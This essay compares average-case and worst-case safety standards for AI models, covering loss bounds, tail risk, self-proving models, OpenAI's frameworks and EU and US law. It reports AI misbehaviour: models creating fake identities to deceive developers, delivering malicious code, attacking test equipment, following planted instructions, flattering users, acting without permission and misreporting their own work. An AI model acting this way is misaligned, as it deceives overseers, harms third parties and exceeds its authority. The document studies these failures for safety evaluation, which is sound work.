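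Let ρ be the most that any single decision can cost, k the number of decisions the model makes before retraining can take account of them, and T the total number of decisions. Christiano's goal is to keep the total loss, compared with an aligned model, within a constant multiple of:

**ρ × k × √T**

If ρ is 1 unit, k is 100, T is 100 million and the constant is 1, the total loss is at most a million units, or 1 percent of the loss if every decision went as badly as possible. Because the limit on total loss grows with the square root of T, the limit on average loss per decision shrinks as use continues. The limit has been proved only for simpler learning problems, but Christiano expects something similar for neural networks.

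The argument does not hold for *high-stakes* failures, where ρ × k, the damage possible before retraining, is large compared with everything at stake. Later training cannot undo an agent's permanent seizure of its developer's servers or the publication of a recipe for a pandemic virus. The same product can have both high-stakes and low-stakes failures. If the pharmacy assistant gives the wrong opening hours, the developer can fix it next week with little harm done. A fatal dose is irreversible for the customer, even if the pharmacy would record it as one loss among many.

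Low stakes don't remove all danger, either. Christiano describes a world in which every important change takes thousands of small steps. A model could still ruin that world gradually if people didn't understand what each step did. Retraining depends on someone recognizing the failures, so an average-case standard is only as reliable as the grader.

### A decision that turns on one number

Suppose a model handles a million uses a day and fails in 100 of them, and each failure causes 1 unit of harm. These common failures cause 36,500 units of harm a year. The model might also cause an irreversible harm of 100 million units.

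| Yearly chance of the rare harm | Expected yearly cost of the rare harm | Yearly cost of common failures | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 1,000 | 100,000 | 36,500 | 136,500 |
| 1 in 2,740 | 36,500 | 36,500 | 73,000 |
| 1 in 10,000 | 10,000 | 36,500 | 46,500 |

If the model's benefits are worth 100,000 units a year, a developer who maximizes expected value would hold it back in the first row and release it in the last. The more valuable fix also differs between these rows. Halving the risk of the rare harm saves 50,000 units a year in the first row but only 5,000 in the last, where halving the common failures would save 18,250.

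Sampling measures the common failures well. A replay of a million conversations would contain about 100 of them, enough to estimate the rate to within about 20 percent. But a rare harm with a yearly chance of 1 in 1,000 occurs once in 365 billion uses. By the rule of three, an assessor would need 1.1 trillion runs without the harm to rule out a higher rate, as many as users would make in 3,000 years. Experience after release wouldn't help much, since even in the first row the model would have a 99 percent chance of going its first ten years without the rare harm.

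A search can change the decision only if the assessor has a starting estimate of the risk. Say an assessor believes there is a 1 percent chance that the model is capable of the rare harm and, if it is, a 10 percent chance per year that the harm occurs. The yearly risk is then 1 in 1,000. The assessor then runs a search that would succeed against 90 percent of capable models and 10 percent of others. If it fails, the 1 percent falls to about 0.11 percent and the yearly risk to about 1 in 8,900, which is enough to favor release. But the assessor had to estimate the original 1 percent and the 10 percent yearly chance of harm without the search.

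An assessor who thinks 1 in 1,000 and 1 in 10,000 are equally likely should use their average, 1 in 1,818, rather than just pick a number between them. At that rate, the expected loss from the rare harm is 55,000 units a year, and ten-elevenths of it comes from the higher estimate. Adding the common failures brings the total to 91,500 units a year, slightly less than the benefits of 100,000, so release is still favored. If the assessor gave the higher estimate more than about a 59 percent chance, the expected losses would exceed the benefits.

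Someone who favors worst-case standards might reject the figure of 100 million and say that no number of minor failures equals the end of civilization. *Clear, Compelling Arguments* (2026) points out that if severity is effectively infinite, even a negligible probability outweighs everything else. A developer could then never justify a release, or rank two options that both carry some chance of the catastrophe. The paper recommends the British safety regulation principle that risk should be "as low as reasonably practicable." Under this principle, a developer would keep adding safeguards until the next one wasn't worth its cost. This avoids multiplying by infinity, but it needs a separate upper limit, because the lowest practicable risk may still be too high.

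### Rules between the two

A *tail average* is the average harm in the worst share of uses, such as the worst 1 percent. The table compares three imaginary models that do the same total harm in 10,000 uses.

| Model | Failures in 10,000 uses | Average harm | Average over the worst 1 percent | Worst single harm |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 590 failures of 1 unit | 0.059 | 1 | 1 |
| B | 90 failures of 1 unit and 10 of 50 units | 0.059 | 5.9 | 50 |
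| C | 1 failure of 590 units | 0.059 | 5.9 | 590 |

The tail average separates A from B, which the ordinary average doesn't. But B and C get the same score, even though C's only failure is far more severe than any of B's. When failures make up less than 1 percent of uses, all the harm falls within the worst 1 percent, so the tail average is 100 times the ordinary average. An assessor could look at a smaller share of uses, but would then need a larger sample to estimate the harm in it.

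Tail averages are more useful for harms that come in degrees and occur fairly often, such as rudeness or bias. *Conformal Tail Risk Control for Large Language Model Alignment* (2025) sets a conformal threshold on an automatic harm score to keep the tail risk below a target. The model then generates answers until one scores below the threshold. If a fifth of its answers to a prompt qualify, this takes five attempts on average.

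*Separate limits by severity* let the developer avoid assigning a number to how bad a catastrophe would be. A company might allow one rude answer in 10,000 uses and one lethal dose in a billion. But the strictest limit applies to the failures that tests measure worst, so a developer may claim to meet it without much evidence. One answer is to require a different kind of evidence for the most severe failures. If no test can show that an agent will order a controlled drug less than once in a billion tasks, the developer can remove its ability to order controlled drugs. Navaie similarly argues that the evidence required should grow with the severity and irreversibility of the harm.

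A developer worried about misuse can set a limit on *the worst case within an attacker's budget*, for example by requiring that experts find no universal jailbreak in 100 hours of work. This standard is achievable, and a failed search of that length is relevant evidence that a model meets it. But attackers share what they find, so the budget has to cover the most capable attacker likely to publish, and the developer has to retest as methods improve. A single budget can also hide categories of harm where a model is easier to attack. Ehghaghi and colleagues found that the computation needed for an attack varied up to about fivefold between categories within one model. The standard also doesn't cover misbehavior that occurs without an attacker.

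One reason for *comparison with models already available* is that withholding a model prevents little misuse if attackers can get the same help elsewhere. Comparison also makes measurement easier, because assessors can run the same search on both models and some of the search's flaws will affect both results. But standards can slip. If each new model is allowed to be 10 percent riskier than the last, the tenth could be about 2.6 times as risky as the original. Regulators could prevent this by fixing the baseline at a certain date, or by comparing against search engines and textbooks instead of rival models. The comparison still covers only the help a model adds to what attackers already have. It doesn't cover accidents, because a second agent that might delete a hospital's records adds to the danger from the first.

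Developers can combine these rules. For example, one company standard quoted in *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025) refers both to attackers with realistic resources and to other available tools. *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* (2026) lists applying the rules consistently across companies as an unsolved problem.

### Guarantees for every input

For some tasks, a worst-case guarantee is possible without finding the worst case. Amit, Goldwasser and colleagues (2025), in *A Theory for Worst-Case vs. Average-Case Guarantees for LLMs*, propose *self-proving models*, which give an answer and then prove it correct to a checking program, the *verifier*. The proof may take several rounds of questions and replies. Two properties matter most:

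- **Soundness.** For every input and every wrong answer, the verifier accepts with probability at most s, whatever model is trying to convince it.
- **Verifiability.** On inputs drawn from a stated distribution, the model gives an answer that the verifier accepts with probability at least β.

Soundness is a worst-case guarantee about the verifier, while verifiability is an average-case property of the model. Together they imply that the model answers correctly at least β − s of the time. The model may still fail on some inputs, but the verifier rejects those answers, so the user finds out.

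The full paper, first posted as *Models That Prove Their Own Correctness* (2024), tests the idea on greatest common divisors. If a model outputs 6 as the greatest common divisor of 30 and 42, it can prove this by supplying 3 and −2. The verifier checks that 6 divides both 30 and 42 and that 3 × 30 − 2 × 42 = 6. The verifier never accepts a wrong answer, because a larger number can't divide both 30 and 42, and a smaller one can't be a sum of their multiples, since every such sum is a multiple of their greatest common divisor.

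A small model trained only to give the answer was right 99.8 percent of the time. The best self-proving version was right 98.6 percent of the time and gave a valid proof 96.0 percent of the time. Users would lose a few correct answers but would never accept a wrong one. Amit and colleagues had to train a model for this single task, and they leave a general-purpose self-proving model to future work.

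The approach requires an exact definition of a correct answer and a verifier that can check an answer with less work than it takes to find one. Much of mathematics and some programming tasks qualify. *Interactive Proofs as a Unified Framework for Evaluating and Leveraging Verifiable Proof* (2026) includes a set of tasks for language models on which the verifier has a chance below 1 in 8 million of accepting a false claim. But a correct answer can still be harmful, and harm has no exact definition.

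Replacing the program with another language model removes the guarantee. *Trust but Verify* (2026) found that on Humanity's Last Exam, a set of very hard questions, this kind of verifier was barely more accurate than chance. More rounds of questions don't help if the verifier lacks the knowledge to spot the error.

*How to Avoid Debate* (Chen, Kalai and Xi, 2026) examines whether proofs can work when correctness depends on human judgment, as in a long contract where a lawyer must approve every passage. The paper cites a proof that this is impossible in general, because if the result could depend on any one judgment, the verifier has to check them all. Its method works when changing a small share of the judgments would not change the result. If a model has misreported more than 1 percent of the judgments, 300 random checks will reveal at least one false report 95 percent of the time. Catastrophic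 failures don't meet this condition, because a single disastrous clause can make the whole contract unacceptable.

Interactive proofs can also help outsiders check a developer's claims about average behavior. *Interactive Proofs of Proximity for Model Evaluation* (Couteau, Melissaris and Paris, 2026) shows that to detect an error of 1 percentage point in a claimed rate, an auditor needs on the order of 10,000 fresh contexts but has to grade only on the order of 100 of them. The developer grades the rest, and the protocol catches false reports. The number of contexts can't be reduced when the true rate is well away from 0 and 100 percent. In this example, the average disagreement between the auditor's and developer's graders must also be below half a percentage point.

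Many products contain a small part that a program can check completely. The pharmacy could require its assistant to enter every recommended dose in a separate field and have a program block any dose above an official maximum. That limit would hold in every context, including a chat where someone has pasted in a faulty table. The program couldn't tell whether a permitted dose is safe for a customer with kidney disease, so the developer would still have to test how the assistant handles such cases.

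## Which standard do developers and regulators apply?

OpenAI judges a new model's most severe risks by the worst the model could do, and its everyday failures mostly by comparison with earlier models. The company's published rules set no failure rate that would block a release, and neither do the European and Californian laws that some of the rules are meant to satisfy.

### Company frameworks

Large developers publish safety policies that tie safeguards to *capability thresholds*, descriptions of dangerous things a model might be able to do. According to METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies*, developers intend to test models without underestimating their full capabilities. This is a worst-case standard because it concerns the most anyone could get out of a model, however rarely people would ask for it.

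OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) has two thresholds, High and Critical, for each type of capability it tracks. A group of OpenAI staff advises on whether the safeguards are good enough, and the company's leadership decides. Crossing a threshold leads to stronger safeguards but doesn't rule out a release. In September 2026, OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra, its first model to reach the Critical level in cybersecurity. With the right tools, the model can find unknown security flaws and exploit them across many well-protected systems without a person guiding each step.

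OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework* explains how the company meets its legal obligations. It covers risks of severe harm, such as a single incident with more than 50 deaths or $1 billion in damage. Parts of it follow worst-case reasoning. OpenAI treats the capabilities testers find in one round as a lower bound on what a model can do, and it has sometimes treated a threshold as crossed because it couldn't rule that out.

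But OpenAI also considers the probability of harm when deciding whether the remaining risk is acceptable, which is closer to expected-harm reasoning. Whether a model has reached a threshold depends partly on "a holistic judgment based on the totality of available evidence."

Suppose a replay of a million conversations turns up no case of the model helping with biological weapons, but a red team finds a universal jailbreak after 40 hours. One adviser might accept the risk because few attackers have the skill or patience for 40 hours of work, while another might reject it because one successful attacker could be enough. The framework has no rule for choosing between these positions.

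For manipulation, such as covert political campaigns, OpenAI relies more on monitoring after release than on tests before it. That makes sense for harms that depend on scale, since a political post that may look harmless on its own could do real damage if 10,000 accounts published versions of it.

The forum post *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework* criticizes the 2025 framework because its sections on safeguards generally don't specify a level of assurance, and concludes that the framework "isn't much of a commitment." That seems right as far as measurement goes, because a company that promises to reduce a risk "sufficiently" could mean that experts needed either one hour or 1,000 hours to defeat its safeguards.

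The standard can also depend on competitors. When OpenAI updated its Preparedness Framework in April 2025, Fortune (2025) reported that the company would consider releasing a model with critical risk if a rival had already released a similar one. OpenAI had previously said that it wouldn't release any model above medium risk.

### Two kinds of figures in one system card

A system card usually contains results from both hard tests and realistic traffic. In June 2026, OpenAI said it based its system cards and launch decisions on challenging prompts, with simulated deployment as an additional source of evidence. The table compares OpenAI's results for GPT-6 Astra and its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol.

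| Measure | GPT-5.6 Sol | GPT-6 Astra | Reduction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tries to get around a warning or access restriction | 64% | 19% | 3.4-fold |
| Causes an unintended outcome in office tasks, without a confirmation policy | 18.8% | 3.4% | 5.5-fold |
| Causes an unintended outcome in office tasks, with the default confirmation policy | 8.0% | 3.0% | 2.7-fold |
| Follows planted instructions at least once in 15 attempts | 27.0% | 8.5% | 3.2-fold |
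| Receives a flag for more serious misconduct in replayed coding work | – | 53% fewer than Sol | 2.1-fold |

Testers chose the situations in the first four rows for their difficulty. The last row comes from replayed coding tasks from OpenAI staff, where OpenAI describes misconduct as very rare overall.

The size of the improvement also differs between hard tests and realistic work, possibly because of how developers choose hard prompts. OpenAI built its set of challenging prompts around cases that existing models handled badly, which puts those models at a disadvantage. Suppose two equally safe models each fail on 1 percent of prompts and share half of those failures. If a developer builds a test only from the older model's failures, the older model will fail on all of it and the newer one on half, so the newer model will look twice as safe.

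Results also depend on the test setup. The confirmation policy tells an agent when to get a user's approval, for example before a purchase. Adding it cut Sol's rate of unauthorized transactions from 38.0 to 7.4 percent, and Astra's from 6.8 to 4.3 percent. A test without the policy measures what the model does by itself, but a customer who gets the policy by default would see a much smaller difference between the two models.

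OpenAI says the replayed work is most useful for judging risk inside the company, because outside customers use the model differently. Staff at an AI company may write clearer instructions than most customers, or give their agents access to more sensitive systems.

For attacks, the card includes both averages and results for repeated attempts. In OpenAI's internal tests, Astra resisted 99.79 percent of planted instructions, up from 96.23 percent for Sol. If each attempt had an independent 0.21 percent chance of success, an attacker with 15 attempts would succeed about 3.1 percent of the time. The 8.5 percent in the table is higher, but it comes from different attacks, which the security company Gray Swan collected in public contests. OpenAI also tests jailbreaks with an attacker that adapts over several turns. Astra passes a test of n attempts only if it gives no unsafe help in any of them.

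### When the evidence conflicts

OpenAI concluded from its tests that Astra was better aligned than Sol. On September 28, 2026, 25 days after the release, the UK AI Security Institute reported that Astra carried out unauthorized attacks in simulations at a higher rate than previous OpenAI models. *Scrapping Astra 6.1 looks like a good call* (Jackson, 2026) quotes the institute's findings that Astra created fake identities to deceive developers and delivered malicious code to open-source projects. In the 100 simulated hacking challenges described earlier, Astra also tried to deliver malicious code much more often than Sol.

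Results from replayed coding work and hacking simulations can easily disagree, but OpenAI had also run its own hacking test, which favored Astra. The company took some of the hardest problems in ExploitGym, a set of hacking exercises in which the model must capture a hidden "flag," and planted a second flag in the equipment that ran the test, where a well-behaved model shouldn't look. OpenAI found that Sol mounted a substantial attack on the planted flags 55.4 percent of the time and Astra never did.

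Sol looks much worse in one set of hacking tasks and Astra looks worse in another, but the permitted contexts were different. OpenAI planted two targets inside the test equipment, while the institute's simulations gave models a chance to attack outside software projects. A model could learn not to attack test equipment without learning to leave other people's software alone. OpenAI warns that Astra's score of zero doesn't establish that the model would respect every limit on its authority in real settings.

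Awareness of testing might also explain some of the difference, since Astra often appeared to recognize the institute's scenarios as simulations. Jackson quotes Robert Kirk, who leads the institute's alignment red team, as still finding the behavior concerning because the model was uncertain in its reasoning and attacked some targets it had described as real.

### GPT-4o and the user trial

In April 2025, OpenAI updated GPT-4o, then ChatGPT's default model, and the new version was markedly sycophantic. It flattered people, validated their doubts and encouraged impulsive decisions. OpenAI later said that the update had done well in offline tests and in an A/B test, which compared the reactions of a small share of users who tried the new version with those of other users. Some expert testers had felt that the model's behavior was slightly off, but OpenAI had no specific pre-release test for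 sycophancy. It released the update anyway and began withdrawing it three days later.

The developer gave more weight to evidence from ordinary use than to the testers' unease. An A/B test improves on a replay of old conversations because real users can respond to the new model. This test still failed because it measured whether people liked the answers, and people often like flattery. When a grader counts failures as successes, a larger sample does not correct the error.

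A random sample of the same conversations might have revealed the problem if the grader could recognize sycophancy, so the case doesn't show that average behavior is the wrong standard. The testers had a general impression that OpenAI's measurements didn't capture. They hadn't found a worst case, meaning a specific prompt with a high elicitation probability. OpenAI later promised to let testers' impressions block a release even when an A/B test looks good.

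### GPT-6.1 Astra and the alignment tests

OpenAI had planned to release GPT-6.1 Astra in October 2026, but confirmed on September 28 that it wouldn't. The Wall Street Journal report *OpenAI Scraps Release of New AI Model Over Safety Concerns* (Zeff, 2026) describes the model as better than its predecessors at completing difficult tasks without human help. Saachi Jain, OpenAI's head of safety systems, said it was worse than its predecessor in two respects and wasn't reliable enough to release safely.

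OpenAI shelved a model that the company said "didn't quite meet the bar" (Ray, 2026, *OpenAI Shelves Newest AI Model After It 'Didn’t Quite Meet the Bar'*). The model didn't always tell users truthfully what it had and hadn't done. It also had problems with what OpenAI calls scope authorization, because it would continue a task without asking permission and sometimes used outside tools and services even when that might be unsafe.

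As far as outsiders know, OpenAI based its decision on alignment tests, and the comparison with the previous model was central. OpenAI hasn't said what failure rate would have been acceptable. Hard tests can support such a decision without an estimate of how often the failures would occur in use. If a new model does worse than the old one on the same tests, the developer has a reason to hold it back, as long as the tests cover situations that matter and the difference isn't due to chance.

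In the card for GPT-6 Astra, OpenAI gives two reasons for taking deception especially seriously. A model that misreports its work is harder for people to supervise, and deception may be a sign that the model puts finishing a task ahead of safety. Misreporting also makes a low measured failure rate less reassuring, because a developer that relies partly on an agent's own reports to find failures will undercount the failures of a dishonest agent.

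*GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol* (Mowshowitz, 2026) reviews the system card for OpenAI's next version, GPT-6.2 Astra, released in November. The model performed about as well as GPT-6 Astra on most alignment tests, but it was more likely to leave out known obstacles when reporting its work and showed more signs of evaluation awareness. Its resistance to jailbreaks also declined, and OpenAI then adjusted which high-risk requests the model refuses.

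OpenAI held back one model partly because of dishonest reporting, and released another, GPT-6.2, that had also become worse in at least one kind of reporting. The two decisions may be consistent, since the problem in GPT-6.2 may have been smaller or less serious, but outsiders can't check without a published threshold. Mowshowitz argues that similar test scores should now count for less, because he expects tests to become more misleading and the challenge to grow. The increase in evaluation awareness supports his argument, although it isn't known whether it raises or lowers scores on these particular tests.

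Developers need evidence before using a model internally as well as before releasing it, because models can do damage while a developer's own staff are using them. OpenAI now requires new models to pass alignment tests before internal use, and GPT-6 Astra also went through a period of restricted use inside the company. According to Jackson, OpenAI plans to build future versions of GPT-6 on the shelved model's base model while working on the failings that stopped the release.

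Jackson thinks OpenAI probably made the right decision but objects to a private company making it alone. Scrapping a model is costly, and rivals may not show the same restraint. Jackson wants governments to assess models and decide whether they are safe enough to release.

### What the law requires

The EU's AI Act places extra duties on developers of general-purpose models with "systemic risk," a category that covers the most capable models. The Act's definition of this risk includes "actual or reasonably foreseeable negative effects" on matters such as public health and safety. Developers must evaluate these models, including by "conducting and documenting adversarial testing," but the Act doesn't specify how long the adversarial search must last, how strong the attacker must be or what result would be acceptable.

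Developers can voluntarily sign the EU's code of practice to show that they comply with the AI Act. Those that sign must set their own criteria for accepting a risk and allow a safety margin. Under OpenAI's framework, the company documents why it considers a model's risks acceptable, along with "reasonably foreseeable conditions under which the justification may no longer hold."

That last requirement could address distribution shift. Under it, the pharmacy in the earlier example might list the appearance of a faulty dosage table as a condition that would invalidate its launch estimate. But people could disagree about whether such a table was reasonably foreseeable, and a developer that didn't think of it wouldn't know to monitor for it.

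California's SB 53 requires large developers to publish a safety framework for catastrophic risk and follow it. The law defines catastrophic risk as a "foreseeable and material risk" that a model will contribute to a sufficiently large disaster. A risk can be foreseeable without being likely, and the law doesn't specify how probable a risk must be to count as material. Developers also describe their own thresholds, so a company with a vague framework may find it easier to comply than one that promises a specific failure rate.

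California's definition of catastrophic risk depends on the harm from a single incident. Once the faulty table had spread, the pharmacy assistant would have given about 9,800 dangerous recommendations per million messages, but to one customer at a time. If each counted as a separate incident, none would come near the threshold, however many people were harmed in total. A developer could therefore follow the law's rules on catastrophic risk without measuring frequent smaller failures like these. Other laws, such as those on product liability, may still apply.

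New York's RAISE Act also regulates the largest developers, and Illinois has passed a law that requires audits. An auditor can check whether a developer ran the tests it promised. But if the developer promised only to keep risk "acceptable," the auditor has no number to compare the results with.

### What outside assessors can check

The evidence an outsider can produce depends on their access. Anyone who can send prompts to a model can search for failures, as the UK AI Security Institute did with GPT-6 Astra. Checking OpenAI's finding that Astra received about half as many flags as Sol would also require access to the staff's coding sessions, the simulator and the grader.

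Outsiders can't replay private conversations, and public ones are only a partial substitute. In late 2026, Anthropic and OpenAI both agreed to give outside assessors closer access to their work. To verify a failure rate, assessors would need to draw their own random sample from the logs, or at least confirm how the developer drew it. With access to the model and internal test results, they could repeat a search or find mistakes in an analysis, but they would still have to trust the developer's description of how people use the model.
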